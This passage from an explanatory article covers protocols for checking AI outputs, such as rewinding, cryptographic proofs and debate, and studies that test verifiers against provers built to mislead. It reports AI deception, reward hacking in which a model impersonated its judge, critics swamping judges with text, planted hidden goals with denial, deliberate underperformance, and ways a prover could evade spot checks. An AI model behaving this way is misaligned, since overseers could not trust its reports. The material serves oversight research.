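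Engineers could also question separate copies of the model that can't communicate, as in cross-examination. But Guan and colleagues show that converting their protocol to use two separate provers may divide the chance of catching a lie by the number of questions. For example, if rewinding catches a false claim two times in three with 100 questions, the two-prover version is only guaranteed to catch it about one time in 150.

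### Checking against recomputing

To measure what the verifier saves, Guan and colleagues used the judge from an early debate experiment, a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The oracle takes six pixels and a candidate digit and returns whether the classifier picks that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random sets of pixels from one image and takes a majority vote.

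Guan and colleagues ran the protocol on 50 images, with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ oracle answers. They set the chance of accepting a false result in a single run to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

| Oracle answers in the computation | Median questions the verifier asked | Verifier's time as a multiple of recomputing |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 |
| 16,384 | 75 | 172 |
| 1 million | 76 | 4.0 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.2 |
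| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 |

The number of questions barely changes because ε stays close to 0.3. Checking becomes faster than recomputing at about seven million oracle answers. The threshold is this high because each answer was a table lookup that took about a quarter of a nanosecond. If a person took a minute over each answer, even the smallest computation would take more than four hours to repeat and about an hour and a quarter to check. On the larger examples, the model took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

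The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but the test was easy. Guan and colleagues chose images with clear majorities, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated these without a prover by sampling about as many answers as it checked. The prover would help more with a narrow majority. If 51% of the answers are yes, it takes about 2,300 random samples to identify the majority with a one-in-six chance of error, whereas the spot checks need about 180. The protocol is most useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, which the test computations didn't do.

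### Assumptions that replace motive

Engineers who use rewinding don't have to estimate the AI's outside interest *B*, but they do have to establish that the computation is robust and that no memory survives the rewinding. Guan and colleagues stress that the guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. If the model could record each question there, it could work out which answers the verifier is checking, report those truthfully and put its false answers elsewhere.

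This assumption is easier to test than one about motive, because it concerns the computer rather than the model's aims. Engineers can disconnect the machine, remove the model's tools and include its random numbers in the saved state. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be isolated. Customers who reach a model through another company's servers can't rewind it without that company's help.

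The verifier also needs a description of the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi list as an open problem the handling of tasks that nobody knows how to do. Engineers cannot run the protocol if they can say what a good audit would conclude but not which series of judgments leads to that conclusion.

Finally, both teams assume the oracle is a fixed function that the prover can also consult. In practice, the AI would have to predict the reviewer's answers, and she might not answer the same question the same way twice. If an honest AI predicts 99% of her answers correctly, it will fail at least one of 180 checks about five times in six, and the verifier will then reject its true output. The engineers could tolerate some mismatches if the computation were more robust. With ε = 5%, they could make 200 checks and allow up to five mismatches. The honest AI would then fail about 2% of the time, and a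 prover that falsified 5% of the answers would pass about 6% of the time.

### Provers with limited computing power

An adversary that may want anything but can't solve certain hard problems falls between a rational prover and an all-powerful adversary. A protocol that is secure against such provers has *computational soundness*. Examples are Chen, Kalai and Xi's hash-tree protocol and their protocol with one oracle question, which relies on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, or *lattice* (the short integer solution problem, or SIS).

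AI models do have limited computing power, so this looks like a safe assumption. But it also requires that the model doesn't know a shortcut, and AI systems spent 2026 finding shortcuts:

- In July, researchers described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) how a model helped them to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. They also found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.
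- In October, OpenAI and Anthropic posted AI-discovered results that, if correct, refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logical puzzles. Guan and colleagues report that cryptographers, assuming these results, derived a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which much of today's internet security relies.
- In December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies' unreleased models had led researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they won't publish their methods.

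None of this is known to break the two protocols. The new algorithm for elliptic curves is *subexponential*, meaning faster than exponential but possibly much slower than polynomial. The definition of computational soundness considers only polynomial-time provers, so an attack of this kind can make the usual key sizes unsafe without invalidating a theorem. For instance, if an attack on a λ-bit key took 2^√λ steps, it would break a 128-bit key in about 2,500 steps. Restoring a security level of 2¹²⁸ would take a 16,384-bit key.

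Anthropic and OpenAI also say that their findings don't affect the new US post-quantum standards. This is some reassurance, because those standards rely on lattice problems and hash functions, the same kinds of tools that Chen, Kalai and Xi use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), thinks that AI attacks could even raise confidence in the hard problems that survive them, if any do.

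Future attacks threaten oversight less than they threaten secrecy. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message and break it years later, but a prover has to cheat during the audit, so an attack discovered in 2030 can't change a verdict from 2026. But the prover may be the most capable cryptanalyst in the world. The weaknesses announced in December had always existed, and for a time only the two companies and the US government knew about them. A model that finds such a weakness could pass an audit whose cryptography everyone else still considers secure.

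Limiting the prover's computing power doesn't remove the need for robustness either, because Barbara and colleagues' impossibility result also covers computational soundness. The assumption mainly makes the verifier faster, and rewinding now gives a similar speedup without it. Rewinding can also make the prover faster. When Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a leading cryptographic proof system for computations without oracles, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the original. It no longer had to hash its proofs, and it could work at a lower security level because the verifier questioned it directly, which gave it only one attempt per run. A prover that works alone can retry in secret until a false proof passes. Cryptography remains useful for customers who can't rewind the model.

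### When a payment rule is already a proof

Some rational protocols also protect against adversarial provers after a small change. Chen, McCauley and Singh worked out a condition for this in 2018. The verifier scales the payments to lie between 0 and 1, runs the rational protocol, ignores the prover's stated answer, and accepts the claim with probability equal to the payment. The chance of acceptance then equals the expected payment, so no strategy can push it above the highest expected payment *R\**(*x*) on the input *x*, whatever the prover wants.

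This gives a classical proof if

min *R\**(*x*) over true claims > max *R\**(*x*) over false claims + 1/γ,

where γ grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. The verifier repeats the protocol and accepts if the number of acceptances is above a suitable threshold. The required number of repetitions grows with γ², so halving the margin quadruples the work.

This condition compares the most a prover can earn on different questions, whereas the reward gap compares what it earns for two answers to the same question.

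The protocol that pays 1 for a proof of "yes" and 1/2 for "no" meets the condition. If the true answer is yes, a prover can always earn 1. If it is no, the most a prover can earn is 1/2, which it gets by answering "no". A false claim of "yes" therefore passes a single run of the converted protocol at most half the time, and passes twenty runs in a row less than once in a million. The converted protocol can prove only "yes", because proving "no" would require the maximum payment to be higher when the true answer is no, and here it is lower.

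The counting protocol fails the condition badly. Suppose Arthur asks whether at least half of a formula's assignments satisfy it, and let *p* be the true fraction. With payments scaled to a maximum of 1, the most Merlin can earn on average is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). He can earn 0.75 when exactly half the assignments satisfy the formula and the correct answer is yes, but 1 when none do and the correct answer is no. The maximum is 0.8125 both for *p* = 1/4, where the correct answer is no, and for *p* = 3/4, where it is yes. This happens because the maximum depends on how predictable the result of Arthur's random test is, and the result is equally predictable whether no assignments satisfy the formula or all of them do.

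A different payment rule is unlikely to fix this. If a one-message rational protocol for this question met the condition, it could be converted into a one-message classical proof, which theorists think can't exist. Engineers who use one message and one random test to learn an exact count are therefore relying on the AI's motives, and they can't remove that reliance by converting the protocol.

### The protocols compared

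The table compares these protocols with debate. Where the number of questions depends on ε, the table assumes a computation that consults a reviewer a million times and is 1%-robust. Error rates are for one run.

| Protocol | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Verifier's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: count paid by the Brier rule | The exact count | The prover computes correctly, and its outside interest is smaller than a tiny reward gap | One question |
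| Rational: proof for "yes", half payment for "no" | The true answer | The prover's outside interest is below 1/6 of the largest payment | Checking one proof |
| Debate with cross-examination, consistent judgments | The true side wins | The debater on the true side wants to win and can find the false step | At most one question |
| Prover-estimator debate | Almost all answers are correct in equilibrium | Both debaters pursue reward, and true answers have stable arguments | A few rounds and one final judgment |
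| Adversarial: checksums | A false output passes with a small probability that the verifier can choose | Robustness | Hundreds of questions or more per level, and work that grows with the computation |
| Adversarial, limited computing power: hash tree | A false output passes at most half the time | Robustness and secure cryptography | 200 questions |
| Adversarial, limited computing power: polynomial oracle | A false output almost never passes | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and SIS is hard | One question, which may be expensive to answer |
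| Adversarial: rewinding | A false output passes at most a third of the time | Robustness, and no memory that survives rewinding | 180 questions, after studying the computation once |
| Recomputing everything | The correct output | None about the prover | A million questions |

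## Testing a protocol with provers made to mislead

The error rates of classical proofs follow from fixed rules and coin tosses, but no theorem gives the error rate of a person or a small model that reads an AI's arguments and decides whether they are convincing. Engineers who depend on such a verifier have to measure how often it accepts a lie, by testing it on questions with known answers against a prover that tries to mislead it.

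Researchers can produce provers that try to mislead in three ways. They can tell a model to argue for a given wrong answer. They can reward a model in training whenever the verifier accepts a wrong answer. Or they can give a model a hidden goal that a false conclusion would serve, then ask it an ordinary question. In the code audit, the engineers could tell the AI to defend a program they know is flawed, reward it in training for each flawed program it gets approved, or train it to favour programs with a certain weakness and then ask for an audit.

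A prover with a hidden goal has to choose between its reward and the conclusion it prefers, as does a prover with an outside interest *B*. Provers that are assigned an answer or rewarded for deception don't face this choice, so experiments with them test what happens once a prover has decided to lie.

### Assigned lies

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, gave the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correct answers to 198 hard multiple-choice science questions and told it to defend wrong ones. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could challenge it for up to twelve rounds. The verifier had not been trained against the prover and didn't know about its instruction. It accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the prover was also instructed to keep its defence convincing and knew that the verifier was a smaller model, the verifier accepted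 18 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

The verifier accepted sincere mistakes more often than assigned lies. In ordinary runs on the same questions, the prover's first answer was wrong 47 times, and the verifier accepted seven of those answers unchanged (14.9%). The sincere mistakes probably fell on the hardest questions, where the verifier was weak too, while the assigned lies also covered questions it could have answered alone. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a companion study, likewise attributes its strong results on this test to chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 32.1% of the prover's wrong first answers and only 25.0% of its right ones. So 6% or 9% would be a poor estimate of this verifier's general error rate.

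People are easier to mislead than those first figures suggest. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz, which they took alone or while chatting with a persuader. Accuracy was 70.2% when people took the quiz alone, 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer, and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, lowered accuracy only to 62.4%. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, deceptive advice lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

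These quiz takers had no training in resisting persuasion, but they learned to resist Claude a little. The share who followed it towards a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed human persuaders showed no such decline.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared a single adviser with a debate. Claude Opus 4.5 either argued alone for a true or false statement about a little-known technology, or debated a copy of itself. About half the human judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. None of the judges had trained against the debaters. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after hearing the arguments.

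| Judge | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | – | 72.3% → 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4's fall in debates could be due to chance, but Gemma's is too large for that. A company that replaces human judges with a cheap model therefore can't rely on results obtained with human judges.

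The averages for a single adviser are hard to interpret. If the adviser argues for the truth half the time, a judge who believes everything and a judge who ignores the adviser and guesses will both get half the answers right. Measuring how often lies succeed requires separating out the sessions in which the adviser lied, as Liu and colleagues did.

A model assigned to lie may also be bad at it. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to one line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can artificially weaken the single-adviser baseline, making debate look better than it is.

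The models instead chose their own positions, so every wrong answer was sincere. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection instead of checking it.

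Experiments in which a prover is assigned to lie date back to the original 2018 debate paper. Two search programs, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, took turns revealing pixels to the digit classifier that Guan and colleagues later reused in their rewinding test. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with random pixels, although the classifier had never trained against a liar.

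Starting in 2023, researchers ran similar tests with language. Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing a single adviser who lied half the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, the adviser caused many of the errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. Two studies in 2024 replaced the debaters with language models and used model judges that had not been trained against them. The studies found clear gains from debate when the judge couldn't see the text, but smaller and less consistent gains when the debaters and judge had the same information. The engineers in the code audit can read the program, so the smaller gains are the better guide to their case.

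### Rewarded lies

A prover told to lie uses the persuasive skill it already has, and training can increase that skill. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, frozen judge accepted its answer. Nobody told the model to deceive, but by 30% of the way through training it was impersonating the judge or another participant in about 90% of its solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. The judge's written reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

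Adding a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer kept the judge's performance stable for much longer. The judge's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. But without a word limit, the critic also learned to cheat, and it soon won on almost every problem by overwhelming the judge with text.

The same team also used an ordinary reward but told the solver to give wrong answers and, in some runs with a weaker judge, told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The solver learned to ignore its instruction because correct solutions won more often, while the critic went on inventing errors because the weak judge believed them. An instruction that training can remove this easily is a poor substitute for a goal that a model would try to protect. Kenton and colleagues call the experiment a relatively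 mild stress test and leave learned misaligned behaviour to future work.

All of these judges stayed fixed while the provers learned to exploit them. *Prover-verifier games* train both sides. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used grade-school mathematics and a single prover model with two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". If *v* is the verifier's score for a solution, the simplest version of the reward is:

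- in the helpful role, *v* if the solution is correct and a fixed penalty if it isn't
- in the sneaky role, *v* if the solution is incorrect and a fixed penalty if it isn't.

In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained a new prover against that verifier. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

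To check that the verifier hadn't adapted to only one opponent, the researchers trained fresh sneaky provers with three different rewards. They counted an attack with the sneaky reward as successful once at least 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as high on average as correct ones. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth round. A prover that falls short of these demanding criteria may still get many wrong solutions accepted.

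Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People judged the later helpful solutions more accurately, but found the later sneaky ones harder to spot. Training against a small model may therefore make a sneaky prover better at fooling people too, although the evidence for this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave their deceptive model the correct answer, so it didn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. The model needed more training steps to find convincing wrong proofs in the second round than in the first, because the verifier had been retrained in between. Kim and Lee used only two rounds and didn't test the results on people.

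A sneaky prover is a rational prover that earns the highest reward for a convincing falsehood instead of the truth. Experiments with sneaky provers show how well a given model deceives after a given amount of training to do so. They don't bound what a model with aims of its own could do, since that model might be larger or have practised for longer. It could also choose when to deceive, whereas a sneaky prover is rewarded only for wrong answers on every problem it gets.

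### A trained verifier for code

*Neural Interactive Proofs* comes closest to the code audit. It took programming problems with correct solutions and used a model to insert a subtle bug into some of the solutions, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. In the main protocol, the prover does best if the verifier approves every program, so it is honest about the correct programs and deceptive about the buggy ones.

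The two models trained together for eight rounds. The best protocols were a conversation with one prover and a conversation with two provers that couldn't communicate with each other. They raised accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. Debate and a protocol with a single message from the prover gained less. However, part of the advantage came from a weak baseline. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses in the training data with the true answers, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little.

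They also ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had fewer of these than the verifier alone, and the protocol with two isolated provers had the fewest. Every protocol improved on this measure with the corrected training data, especially debate.

This count matters because the theory behind the experiment concerns the worst case. *Neural Interactive Proofs* proves that its main game matches a valid proof system at equilibrium if the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover picks its best reply, and both are scored on their worst inputs. Ordinary training minimizes average error instead, and the two goals coincide only under regularity conditions that real problems may not meet.

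### Hidden goals

To see whether a prover will lie when it has a choice, researchers have to give it a reason to lie and then not interfere. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) does this by giving the model a task and, in its standing instructions, an objective it must keep secret. In a control condition, the model gets only the task. The researchers collected 20 transcripts per model in each condition, recorded whether the model achieved the secret objective, and had GPT-4.1 rate how suspicious each transcript looked.

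*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses eight models that researchers had trained to behave in a certain way and deny it when asked. Seven came from the UK's AI Security Institute. One of the eight answers mathematics questions wrongly in English and correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. Another steers users away from requests that would increase animal suffering and conceals why.

Both studies are about exposing hidden aims, but engineers could also use models with such aims to test a reward rule. They might train one copy of the auditing AI to try to get programs with a certain weakness deployed, and leave a second copy unchanged. Both would audit the same flawed programs for the same reward. If only the first copy reported "no flaw", the engineers could increase the reward it loses for a false report until it reported the flaws. That would show how large the reward gap must be to outweigh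 this particular goal.

The result might not apply to a goal that arose by itself, because the experimenters chose the planted goal's strength. The planted behaviour may also be a reflex. A model can get mathematics wrong in English without having a goal, and such a model wouldn't weigh a penalty or plan around a verifier as a schemer would.

### When the verifier fails, and when it passes

A failure is the easier result to interpret. One accepted lie refutes the claim that no strategy can mislead this verifier, and a high rate of accepted lies shows that such strategies are easy to find. A failure doesn't show that the deployed AI would lie, and retraining the verifier may help. If the engineers are relying on payments to deter lies, a failure shows how much they depend on *B* being small.

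A passing result applies only to the provers, verifier and kind of questions tested. Even within those limits, sampling error is considerable. With 18 accepted lies out of 198, the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 6% to 14%. If none had been accepted, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

The verifier may also have passed the test for the wrong reason. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that, under one of their rewards, the helpful and sneaky provers wrote so differently that the verifier could tell them apart by style, without checking the mathematics. A sneaky prover that wrote in the helpful style would get past such a verifier. Alternatively, the test prover may not have tried hard, because a model whose goals would be served by the adoption of a weak protocol has a reason to lie badly in the test.

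The effort spent trying to break the verifier is more informative than a single error rate. A result such as "no exploit in 8,000 training steps" at least shows how hard someone tried, and engineers can compare that with the practice the real prover could get.

### A more capable prover

A more capable prover can repeat any argument that worked for a weaker one, so against an unchanged verifier, the measured rate of accepted lies is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. How much higher the rate could go depends on how the verifier's errors are distributed. Suppose it accepts 9% of lies. If any given argument for a false claim has a 9% chance of convincing it, a prover that can predict its reaction could draft 20 different arguments and have an 85% chance of finding one that works. If the verifier instead believes every lie about 9% of topics and none about the rest, a prover that knew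 those topics could lie only about them and always succeed.

Repeating the protocol makes errors rarer in classical proofs, but it does not reduce errors on a topic where the verifier is always wrong. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy when they enlarged panels of model judges from three to seven.

Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the system it oversaw grew stronger. They also cite earlier evidence that larger models are better critics, though their answers are also harder to criticize. Debate might therefore remain effective as models grow stronger, provided the critic tries to win.

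### A larger stake

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that a judge's accuracy is a misleading measure of a protocol, because current models mostly tell the truth and a judge who adopts their answers scores well without overseeing anything. The paper proposes measuring how much more reward the AI earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. This measure is an experimental counterpart of the reward gap Δ, except that it is an average over questions and Δ is a minimum.

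The same two quantities show what a larger stake does. Suppose a prover earns 1 whenever the verifier accepts its answer, and also gains *B* if the verifier accepts a particular false one. Let *a* be the chance that the verifier accepts the truth and *e* the chance that it accepts the lie. Lying pays if

*e*(1 + *B*) > *a*, or *B* > *a*/*e* − 1.

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed Claude to the right answer 88.6% of the time and to the wrong one 45.7% of the time. A persuader paid for each success would have earned more by lying if *B* exceeded 0.94. For Zhang and colleagues' science questions, where 66.9% of true answers and 9.1% of lies were accepted, the threshold for *B* is about 6.4.

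The chance *e* also varies from question to question, and the prover's stake determines which questions it lies about. If the verifier always accepts the truth, a prover with *B* = 0.25 lies only where it has more than an 80% chance of being believed. With *B* = 9, it lies wherever the chance is above 10%. The prover with the larger stake succeeds on a smaller share of its lies but gets more lies accepted in total. A larger stake also gives the prover reason to work harder on each lie, which raises *e*. An error rate measured on assigned lies doesn't reflect these effects, because the experimenters chose which questions the prover lied about.

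### Checks with a known chance of exposing a lie

The theoretical half of Zhang and colleagues' paper avoids relying on a measured rate by counting only checks whose chance of exposing a false claim follows from the task. Let *q* be the largest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the smallest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. After *n* checks, a false claim survives with probability at most

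[1 − *c*(1 − *q*)]^*n*,

whatever the prover says and however much it wants to be believed.

In one example, an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers. A person who redoes the whole multiplication makes no sampling error but may make a mistake, and with *c* = 0.938 a false result passes up to 6.2% of the time. Alternatively, the person can multiply both sides of the claim by a random column of zeros and ones, a much smaller calculation that exposes a wrong result at least half the time. With five such checks, and *c* at about 0.99 for each, a false result passes at most 3.3% of the time, while a true result still passes at least 91% of the time. More checks would lower the 3.3% bound further, but they would also lower the 91% bound, because each check gives the person another chance to make a mistake.

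Both values of *c* are assumptions, and the paper's simulations don't estimate them because no people took part. Both values also have to hold when the prover writes its replies to confuse the person checking them. A bound of this kind applies whatever the prover's motive, but it still depends on how reliably people check a hostile prover's replies.
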